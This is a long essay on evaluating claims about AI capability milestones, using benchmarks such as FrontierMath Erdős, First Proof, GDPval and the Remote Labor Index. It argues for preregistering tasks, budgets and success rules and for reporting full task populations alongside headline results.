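After other milestones, harder versions of the task took much longer to achieve. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while two researchers worked the throttle and brakes. Most of the route was motorway, the easy part of driving. The public could not hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel until 2020, and then only in part of Phoenix. Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, 11 years before a model passed the stricter version, and the later model worked on entirely different principles.

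Neither side's examples are a fair sample. People remember FrontierMath because models saturated it so quickly, and the minivan because the delay was so long. Suppose that 30 out of 100 milestones lead to general ability within two years, and that people remember 80% of those but only 10% of the other 70. They will remember 24 fast cases and seven slow ones, and conclude that 77% of milestones lead to general ability that quickly, when the true figure is 30%. To estimate the real figure, someone would have to list milestones as they happen, using a rule that doesn't depend on what comes next, and recheck them all after a fixed time.

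Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolating from past results works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. Tier 4 was in the first group from the start, since some model could always solve a few of its problems. For tasks AI can't do at all, he prefers to reason from their inherent difficulty and how much data exists for them. On that view, a success in mathematics is little evidence about when robots will do the laundry, whether soon or far in the future.

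### Sceptics choose too

A claim that AI can't do a task is harder to support than a claim that it can. One success is enough to prove that a system can do the task, but a failure shows only that a particular model failed with a particular setup and budget. Sceptics also have plenty of failures to choose from.

The simplest method is to pick the hardest task left. "The best AI fails on 97% of important Erdős problems" is a fair description of Astra's benchmark score, but all 68 conjectures in the benchmark were still open in August 2026. AI had already solved the unit distance problem and two others that Adamczewski and Bloom call famous, so those three could not be included. A test built only from open problems leaves out every problem AI has solved, so it will always make AI look weak.

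A sceptic can also be selective, by choosing a weak setup or an unflattering table. EconoTimes (2026) put both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in one headline, but a critic could quote the 62.7% alone as easily as OpenAI quoted the 99.9%. In the tables OpenAI published with Astra, the model comes fourth on one general index and last on Humanity's Last Exam. An article that reported only those two results would be accurate, but as selective as a press release that left them out.

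Testing an old or cheap model has a similar effect, even when nobody intends it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how common this is in academic research. They searched a scholarly database for papers on language models dated January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 evaluated a model. For 12,668 of these, they could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

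| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Median gap behind the best available model | 10.45 points |
| Growth of the gap | 4.07 points a year |
| Abstracts that draw conclusions about "AI" in general | 52.5% |
| Full-text papers that give the date of the test | 18.4% |
| Full-text papers on reasoning models that say whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |

For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart, so the typical paper was further behind the best model than that. A paper might test GPT-4o mini without tools and conclude that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who read only the abstract would have no way of knowing how little had been tried. (This example is the auditors' own invention. They decided in advance not to single out real papers.)

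The gap is real, but the headline figure is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of the test and the auditors had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did state a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Researchers who report dates may also be more careful to use recent models, or the estimated dates may be too late.

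Gringras and Salahshoor also stress that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't rerun any of the studies on better models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They also don't accuse anyone of choosing weak models on purpose. Slow publication and the price of access could produce the same pattern. If a study tested a two-year-old model, a finding that AI can do a task still stands, but a finding that it can't is probably out of date, or at least needs another test.

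### The evidence each claim needs

A test on tasks newly drawn from the reference class is the most useful evidence for any claim that goes beyond the original task. The second round of First Proof came close to such a test. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published, and the organisers ran four AI systems on them. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That figure combines the results of all four systems, so any single system may have passed fewer.

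New tasks also expose leakage. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but its tables show a score of 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new tasks may be harder, but the lower score is the better starting point for estimating how the model will handle new software.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system did this once | A checked result, a search for earlier solutions and an account of any human help |
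| It can do this task reliably | Repeated runs on the same task, with failures and costs |
| It usually succeeds on tasks of this kind | Results on newly drawn tasks from a stated reference class |
| It will do as well in another field | Newly drawn tasks from that field |
| AI is improving quickly at this | Old and new models on the same tasks, with the same scoring and budget |
| AI can't do this yet | Several attempts by the best current models, with good tools and a realistic budget, and the date of the test |

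## Fixing the tasks before the attempt

A developer who tests a model on newly drawn tasks can still draw several sets and announce only the one with the best result. Preregistration prevents this. Before the attempt, the developer publishes a dated record of the tasks, the metric and the success rule, so anyone can later check the announcement against it.

A capability claim needs eight entries. In the invented example below, a company wants to claim that its model solves more than 5% of the open problems on a public list.

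| What to fix | Example entry | What the company could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | 60 problems, drawn at random on 1 March from the 400 that the list marks as open that day | Drop the problems that went badly |
| Metric | Share of the 60 problems fully solved | Count partial results if full ones are scarce |
| Success rule | A computer accepts a proof of the exact statement filed with the plan; the claim holds if the model solves at least seven | Settle for an easier reading of a problem, or lower the bar |
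| Model version | The version released on 20 February, at its highest reasoning setting | Try several and report the best |
| Budget | $200 and 24 hours per problem, at public prices | Keep paying until something works |
| Number of attempts | One per problem | Rerun the near misses |
| Human help | None beyond the standard prompt filed with the plan | Give hints |
| Stopping date | 31 March; unfinished attempts count as failures | Stop after a lucky week |

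The threshold of seven is based on the 5% in the claim. A model that solves exactly 5% of such problems would solve three out of 60 on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Five successes, a rate of 8%, would be too few, because the same model would do at least that well 18% of the time.

In mathematics, the success rule has to include the wording of each problem. For example, an AI system resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements in Lean, but those nine belong to only seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. For one of the other three, the answer depended on what "density" meant.

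A product name is too vague to identify the model version, because a company can update a model without renaming it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends pinning the version for this reason.

### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have long experience of registering studies. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, but all 25 later trials were.

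| Effect on the main outcome | Before 2000, not registered | 2000 or later, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 registered trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the two that did succeed are among the 12. That is close to the 57% from before 2000.

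But the registered trials all came later, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found no support for some rival explanations. For example, researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods, and trials this large nearly always get published, so unpublished failures probably don't explain the drop. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the drop.

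Some psychology journals go further and offer registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

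Scheel and her co-authors think a plausible reason is less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both. The two groups may also have tested different kinds of ideas. Researchers who expect a negative result gain the most from a promise to publish regardless, so they may choose registered reports for their more doubtful hypotheses.

Registration without that promise may achieve less. In 193 pairs of psychology studies on similar topics, one preregistered and one not, the average shares of positive results were 69% and 68%, respectively. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which makes real effects easier to detect, but adjusting for sample size made no difference.

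Registration also does little if nobody compares the final paper with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed a standard under which authors should report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

| What the audit found | Result |
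|---|---|
| Trials with at least one undeclared discrepancy | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Trials that left out a planned primary outcome altogether | 13 of 67 (19%) |
| Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes correctly reported | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365, or about five per trial |

The 87% doesn't mean that seven trials in eight reached a false conclusion. One missing secondary outcome was enough to count, and the auditors did not judge whether a discrepancy would mislead doctors. They also accepted any change that the article declared. (They added two outcomes to their own study at the end, and declared them.)

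Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, and two journals rejected every letter. Checking a trial took the auditors one to seven hours, partly because they had to search protocols and old registry entries for the original plan. An AI company can make checking much easier by putting its plan on one page and linking to it from the announcement.

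The audit is compatible with Kaplan and Irvin's finding. The trials they studied were large and publicly funded, often with the institute closely involved, and may have kept to their plans better than most. COMPare could also measure how often authors departed from their plans only because those plans were on record.

### Sixty-eight conjectures at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, fixes nearly everything in the table of eight entries. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures, which cover 65 problems, from the 652 problems then open on his website. He required at least that a solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one $300 attempt at each conjecture, with up to 72 hours of working time. The model worked without human help or internet access, but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

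The success rule leaves almost nothing to judgement. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and the model must prove either that statement or its negation. A checking program in a separate, sealed environment accepts the proof only if it proves exactly the required statement and adds no assumptions. So a model can't succeed by proving an easier theorem that looks similar, or by tampering with its own copy of the software.

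GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by resolving two conjectures within the $300 limit, at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, scored zero. Astra resolved a third conjecture in the same run, but that solution cost $405. Attempts could exceed the limit because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software that tracked spending used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost at the real prices and counted only solutions within $300.

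The third was a disproof of problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". It may have been the oldest Erdős problem still open, so the disproof would have been good publicity for a company. But it had exceeded the limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score and reported it separately.

The failures needed no such correction, because a model that fails with $550 has also failed with $300. However, the wrong prices may have affected how Astra worked. When it had actually spent $300, its budget display still showed about $140 remaining, and it might have hurried if the display had been correct. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted this flaw because the alternative was to discard the run.

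The three costs also show why the budget has to be fixed first. If Astra had worked the same way under every limit, its score would have been zero with a limit of $200 per conjecture, 3% with $300, and 4% with $450. All three limits are reasonable. Someone who chose the limit after seeing the costs could have reported either that Astra was no better than the other models or that it had solved one of Erdős's oldest problems.

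Further attempts brought Astra's total to five out of 68 (7%), for more than $220,000, but they did not follow these rules. Adamczewski and Bloom say the total should not be read as a benchmark score. The number of attempts and the budget varied between conjectures. The other four models got no extra attempts, so comparing Astra's five with their zero would be unfair.

The same paper introduces the list and reports the first scores, so readers have to trust its account of which came first. This problem doesn't arise for later models, because the list is already public and nobody can quietly drop a conjecture that a new model fails to solve.

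### Problems with secret answers

First Proof takes the opposite approach and uses problems that each already have a short proof, which the mathematician who contributed the problem has never published or posted online. The organisers therefore know that answers exist, but a model can't have seen them.

In the first round, OpenAI ran its own model, and outsiders had to rely on the company to report how many runs it made and how much human help the model received. In the second round, the organisers, who had no product to sell, ran the AI systems themselves and decided both.

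They also organised the grading like journal peer review. Thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions, one fewer than four systems would produce on ten problems. Each submission had two or three referees, and neither side knew who the other was. Referees considered the novelty of a proof, the quality of the writing and the accuracy of the citations. They could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof.

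| | FrontierMath Erdős | First Proof, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 68 open conjectures | 10 solved but unpublished problems |
| Does a solution exist? | Nobody knows for certain | Yes |
| Who decides? | A proof checker | Two or three referees |
| What happens to a nearly correct proof? | It fails | Referees can ask for revisions |
| What does testing another model require? | Computing time | More refereeing, and new problems once the answers are out |

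A model's failure is therefore more informative in First Proof, where a mathematician has already solved each problem in a few pages. An open conjecture may be too hard for anyone, and possibly neither the statement nor its negation can be proved in Lean. A model may also find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, particularly if the argument relies on standard theorems missing from Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore think that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

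But ten problems are very few. In the second round, seven of the ten received at least one passing grade. Even if those ten were a random sample of such problems, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Adamczewski and Bloom also think First Proof's problems may not be hard enough for current AI systems.

### Development is exploratory

Machine learning researchers often object that they can't plan their work in advance because they build models by trial and error. For this reason, McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, thought that copying preregistration directly from epidemiology would probably be impractical. They suggested other checks, such as regularly releasing new data or rotating which part of a dataset serves as the official test.

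New data stops researchers from tuning a model to an old test, but not from choosing a flattering metric. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post. If the task is to say whether a post will get at least ten shares, a model can be right nearly 100% of the time, because very few posts get that many. If the task is to predict the number of shares, the model explains only about 35% of the variation.

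They propose a form in two parts that leaves room for exploration:

1. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome they want to predict, the test data, the metric and the methods they will compare against.
2. They then train and adjust their models as freely as they like, without touching the test data.
3. Before the final test, they record the finished model, say whether anyone has seen the test data, and declare any changes to the first part.

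Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to an approach before they began training. One had registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average, later decided that the most common answer would be better, and kept to the plan anyway. But three of the six said they would respond to a disappointing test score in ways that involved going back to the test data. Filling in the form evidently doesn't teach people why the rule exists. The trial was too small to show whether registration makes results more accurate.

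A company can likewise spend a year exploring on practice problems and register its plan the week before the final test, because only the claim has to be registered.

An existence claim doesn't require anyone to announce the task beforehand. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture would be no more correct if OpenAI had said in advance that it would try.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents a debate between two invented philosophers. One of them, Socart, worries that preregistration would favour work that tests a prediction over work that explores how a model behaves. He also tells a story about two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect one technique to beat its rivals. On the first three datasets, a rival wins. Ann publishes that result and vaguely presents it as what she had expected. Bob keeps looking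 until he finds three datasets on which his favourite wins.

Both mislead their readers, but Ann at least reports a real finding, while Bob's conclusion depends on the datasets he picked. Punishing every change of plan could push people like Ann to behave like Bob, so Søgaard and colleagues recommend letting researchers reclassify a study as exploratory. Similarly, a company whose registered claim fails could still announce something unexpected that its model did, as long as it says it had planned to test something else.

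### Lists leak and age

Once somebody solves a problem on a public list, the solution may enter the training data of later models, which could then repeat it. Adamczewski and Bloom propose removing any conjecture resolved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest.

This keeps the comparison fair but changes what a score means. Removing the five conjectures that Astra has resolved leaves 63, on which Astra scores zero. A later model that resolved two of the 63 would score 3%, the same as Astra's original score, so a chart of the two scores would show no progress even though the later model had succeeded where Astra had failed. A registered plan should therefore specify how the developer will treat tasks that somebody solves before the test, and should require old models to be rescored on the remaining tasks.

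Secret problems avoid this for only one round. Once the answers are out, the organisers need new problems, and the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. To compare the rounds, they would have to run at least one earlier system on the new problems.

Søgaard and colleagues raise a related difficulty with fixed datasets. A researcher who has already worked with a dataset knows something about it, so strictly speaking each dataset allows only one preregistered study. Since few papers in the field introduce new data, Socart concludes that preregistration would be useless for most of them. His opponent, Zeny, replies that researchers rely too much on old benchmarks, and that a rule that led them to create new tests would be an improvement.

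### Whoever picks the list sets the difficulty

Registering the tasks in advance doesn't stop people from choosing ones that favour their side. A company can honestly register a list full of tasks it expects to pass, and a sceptic can register one full of tasks that nobody can do.

Bloom calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". He looked for problems that seemed most interesting and difficult, and set no upper limit on difficulty. Astra's 3% is therefore its score on one expert's list of the most important problems, and its rate on all 652 open problems could be quite different. To estimate that rate, Epoch AI would have to sample the 652 at random.

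The tasks on a list can also overlap. Seven of Bloom's problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and he concedes that a single new insight could conceivably settle all seven. Three of the 68 conjectures give different answers (five, six and seven) to the same famous colouring problem, so proving any one would disprove the other two. A model that proved one could score three out of 68 with one idea, more than Astra scored in the whole run.

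Some lists include impossible tasks. Another Epoch AI benchmark has 50 open problems, each to be solved by producing an object that a computer can check. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of them have no solution of that kind. If the true share is 40%, a perfect system would score 60%, and a reader who didn't know this might attribute the missing 40% to a lack of ability.

The best protection is to have someone with no stake in the result choose the tasks and publish both the pool they came from and the rule for choosing them. Running an older model on the tasks before the test also helps. If last year's model already solves 90% of them, a high score by the new one is not much of a milestone. If no existing system or human expert can solve any of them, a score of zero is little help in comparing the new model with the old one.

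### Rehearsing before registering

The most serious objection is that a developer can run the whole test in private, see that it succeeds, and then register that success as a prediction. Søgaard and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which the Greek physician Hippocrates has two ideas about soldiers with head injuries. He looks at the soldiers first, finds that only one of the ideas fits, and registers that one, so the date on his plan is genuine even though he already knew the answer.

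Researchers who use language models to label data can adjust the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol to address this. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody outside the company that makes that model can test the procedure on it before registering.

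The team tested the protocol on two questions whose answers they knew. In one, models had to say which of 100 peer reviews were written by AI. All the reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was presumably none. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on each question. They counted a result as a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

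The team registered its own experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had produced a false finding on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration, but only one did so again on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, 17 of 23 false findings about reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 about diets (73%) disappeared on the next model.

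These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because some of the false findings were weak to begin with. Someone who judged the diaries by tossing a coin would have about a 31% chance of picking the later day at least 53 times out of 100. A second set of tosses would therefore fail to repeat a lucky result 69% of the time, close to the 73% in the study.

The results for Grok 4.20 suggest judging the protocol by comparing combinations that had produced a false finding on GPT 5.4 with those that had not. On Grok, one of the seven that had (14%) produced a false finding, compared with four of the 15 that had not (27%). With so few cases the difference means little, but there is no sign that rehearsing on the old model helped. The protocol seems to remove the benefit of rehearsal but not the ordinary risk of a false finding. It also preserved real effects. When the team altered the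 diet data so that the later day really was lower, the next model detected the effect about as often as a repeat on the same model did.

The protocol adds little delay, since the average wait for the next eligible model would have been about two weeks. But it can't protect against a company that tests its own models, because the company has access to them before anyone else. Such a company has to use tasks that haven't been written yet. For example, it could register a plan to enter the next round of First Proof or a future competition. It could still practise on similar problems, but if that raises its score on the new ones, the model has really improved.

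A developer can also register many plans and reveal only the one that worked. Hofman and colleagues note that two popular registration sites, OSF and AsPredicted, let authors keep a plan private until they choose to release it. If a developer filed 20 private plans, each with an independent 5% chance of succeeding by luck, it would have a 64% chance of at least one success, and the filing date on that plan would be genuine. Developers should therefore make each plan public the day they file it. If a plan has to stay secret for a while, the developer should at least say how many others it has filed.

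### When the plan has to change

Even an honest developer may have to depart from a plan, because prices change, software breaks and companies withdraw models. Some recent AI studies had such problems or were registered late.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) is based on a plan registered when one model's overall accuracy on two of the tests was already known. Readers can see this in the registration and treat those results with more caution than the rest. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked the predictions, pass marks, prompts and scoring scripts in a dated file before collecting any data. Their rule was to leave that file unedited even if they later found a flaw, so that nobody could quietly relax a standard.

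The last of the four studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) had a much stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation would reduce every claim in the study to "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdict on any of that study's claims. The rule removes the temptation to explain a deviation away, but it treats a harmless change as severely as a new metric chosen after seeing the results. It might also tempt a less scrupulous team not to record its deviations.

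At the other extreme, Lu and colleagues list 147 amendments in their registered audit of how scoring choices affect model rankings. They dated every amendment, kept the predictions that failed and labelled some later choices as exploratory. This openness is commendable, but few readers will check 147 changes, even with the team's one-line summaries.

For most milestone claims, it is enough to give the result under the original rule first, then explain what changed and whether anyone had seen the results before the change. Adamczewski and Bloom did this with the $405 disproof. They kept the $300 limit, explained the mistake about prices and reported the disproof separately, so a reader who thinks the limit was too strict can count the disproof and get three out of 68.

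## Reporting the full set of tasks with the result

Many milestone claims have no registered plan, often because nobody expected the success. The developer can still make such a claim much easier to judge by publishing the set of tasks it came from, which usually takes no more than a page.

Suppose a company announces "AI deciphers 800-year-old letter that experts could not read". Two specialists have confirmed the reading, so the success is real. In this invented case, the company could attach the following form:

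| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Population | The 300 documents that one archive's catalogue marks as unread |
| How we picked the tasks | We took the 80 that the archive had already photographed in infrared |
| Number tried | 80, with one run each |
| Result on each | 6 fully read, 14 partly read, 60 not read; the attached list gives the result for every document |
| Difficulty | The archive had graded all 80 for fading years earlier. All six successes are among the 20 least faded, and the letter in the headline ranks fourth |
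| Cost, including failures | $9,600 for computing and 160 hours of specialists' time |
| Who chose, and when | An engineer chose the 80 before the runs. The press office chose the letter from the six successes afterwards |

An honest headline would now be something like "AI reads 6 of 80 documents that experts had not read, all 6 among the less faded". It is still true that AI deciphered a letter experts had not read. But each successful reading cost an average of $1,600 in computing, although the run that read the letter cost only $120. An archivist with a badly faded charter also learns that the system read none of the 60 most faded documents.

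I also changed "could not read" to "had not read", because an unread document, like an "open" Erdős problem, may be one that nobody has seriously tried.

### One letter, many populations

The list of individual results is the most useful part of the form, because readers can regroup it. The famous letter belongs to several populations at once, and each gives a different success rate:

| Population that includes the letter | Fully read | Rate |
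|---|---|---|
| Photographed letters by the same scribe | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| The 20 least faded photographed documents | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| All photographed documents | 6 of 80 | 7.5% |
| All unread documents in the archive | At least 6 of 300 | At least 2% |

All four rates are correct. This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in the 19th century. Any case belongs to indefinitely many populations, and nothing about the case itself determines which population's rate we should use as its probability.

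The right choice depends on what the reader wants to know. Somebody who has found another letter by the same scribe should care most about the top row, and a library that wants its whole collection read should care about the bottom one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible, but narrower classes contain fewer cases, which makes their success rates less certain. Three successes out of four, for example, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

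Narrow classes are also easy to invent after the fact. The company could keep adding details (the scribe, the decade, the type of ink) until the class included only letters exactly like this one, where its record is one out of one. A broad class can mislead in the other direction. For example, a sceptic could divide the six successes by the number of damaged documents in Europe.

A workable compromise is to report both the set of tasks the developer tried and the larger set that an ordinary reader would take the headline to be about. Here the company would report that the system read 6 of the 80 documents it was tested on, and that the archive has another 220 that nobody has tested. The rate for all 300 could then be anywhere from 2%, if the system failed on every untested document, to 75%, if it read them all. That range is too wide to be useful, so the 7.5% can't be taken as the rate for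 the whole archive.

To narrow the range, the company could draw 40 of the 300 documents at random, photograph any that need it and run the system on them. If the system read two of the 40, the estimate for the whole archive would be 5%, with a range of roughly 1% to 17%. The computing would cost $120 per document, or $4,800 in total, which is half of what the company has already spent.

The company should define both populations by properties that somebody could check before the attempt, such as "unread documents in the catalogue". If it defines a population as "documents suited to AI", it can exclude every failure afterwards by calling the document unsuited.

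In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its "generalized accuracy", which is its accuracy on the larger population of questions the benchmark samples. Future Ethics says evaluators often confuse the two. Suppose a model always answers the same 30 of a benchmark's 60 questions correctly. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 50%, but if the 60 questions are a random sample, its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%.

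NIST's method separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers, and it also estimates each question's difficulty. NIST tried it on 22 models and three common benchmarks. The difficulty estimates could help a developer fill in the form, but a margin of error can't correct for questions picked for convenience.

### Two tests of paid work

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test of professional office work. Axios covered it under the headline *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). The following month, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects. *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article about the index, reported that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks".

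The results of the two tests differ just as sharply for a single model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5's work was at least as good as a professional's on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | Nine sectors, each more than 5% of US GDP | 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace |
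| What remained | 44 occupations | 23 categories |
| Source of the tasks | Experts devised 30 for each occupation | Mostly past projects bought from freelancers |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Text and office files | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| What counts as success | Experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | Evaluators judge it at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client |
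| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

For GDPval, OpenAI selected occupations by pay and kept those in which at least 60% of the work is non-physical, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) explains. An average of five people then worked on each task. The tasks therefore resemble professional work, but nobody had paid for them as jobs.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started with real freelance transactions but left most of them out of the final set. The team first removed 21 of Upwork's 64 categories. They excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web viewer (such as back-end programming). They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers, at an average price of $41 per work sample. After several rounds of review,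 the final set had 240 projects, including some the team had found or commissioned elsewhere.

Each filter has a practical reason, but together they changed the mix of work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the index leans towards multimedia because its output has to be inspected. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which current models do much better than multimedia work. This difference probably explains most of the gap between the two scores, but nobody has tested this by collecting both kinds of task in both ways.

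The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index than on the shorter ones, so length does not seem to explain the result, even though the average project in the index takes a person four times as long. Models still fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finish in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours. The hours a person needs would therefore be a poor measure for the form's difficulty entry here, although METR relies on it for software tasks. Whoever fills in that entry should check that the system fails more often on the tasks rated harder.

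A business needs to know which test its own work resembles. If 80% of its tasks are like GDPval's and 20% are like the Remote Labor Index's, GPT-5.5 should match a professional on about 69% of its tasks overall. With the proportions reversed, the figure is 22%.

Weighting also matters within a single test. When the index came out, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were cheaper than average, so it earned only $1,720 of the $143,991 that the freelancers had charged for the whole set, or 1.2%. Either figure is a reasonable answer to "how much remote work can AI do?", but the share of projects is about twice the share of paid work.

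### What the latest scores cover

By July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the top score, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. Better models account for only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

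Fable 5's earlier score is a good example of how to report an incomplete set of tasks. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, recounts that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 scored 16.1% on those, and the Center for AI Safety also gave a worst case of 14.6%, which assumes that the model would have failed all 22 missing projects. That was still well above every other model, so readers could trust the ranking without waiting for the remaining results. The later figure of 15.8% is between these two scores.

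The same arithmetic shows how little we can infer from the index about remote work in general. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. If every category counts equally and Fable 5 averages 15.8% over those 23, its rate over all 64 could be anywhere from 6% to 70%, depending on how it does in the 41 omitted categories. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the omissions and point out that an AI scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they had to exclude.

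The whole economy is an even broader class of tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to an official American list of occupations and tasks, and found that they cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks (5%). (Mercor makes one of the benchmarks.) *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) started from the official list instead. It derived more than 6,000 tasks from the list and states that these are limited to text-based tasks that a language model can address, so readers can see both the restricted set and the full list it came from.

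GDPval's recent record is harder to follow. The tables that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 don't include a GDPval score. OpenAI may have left it out because the benchmark was already close to its ceiling. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs new models, including Astra, on GDPval tasks, but it compares them with one another and not with human work, so its results can't show whether Astra matches professionals more often than GPT-5.5 did.

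Epoch AI has tested a much narrower population of tasks, its own staff's work. The 11 tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These results can both be true, because a manager may still send back a draft that satisfies two thirds of the requirements. Epoch AI's managers can act on figures like these directly, but a law firm would have to test its own tasks.

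### Who could ask for the form

The most relevant official guidance is NIST's AI 800-2, which covers how to choose and run automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and how to analyse and report the results. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary, so companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

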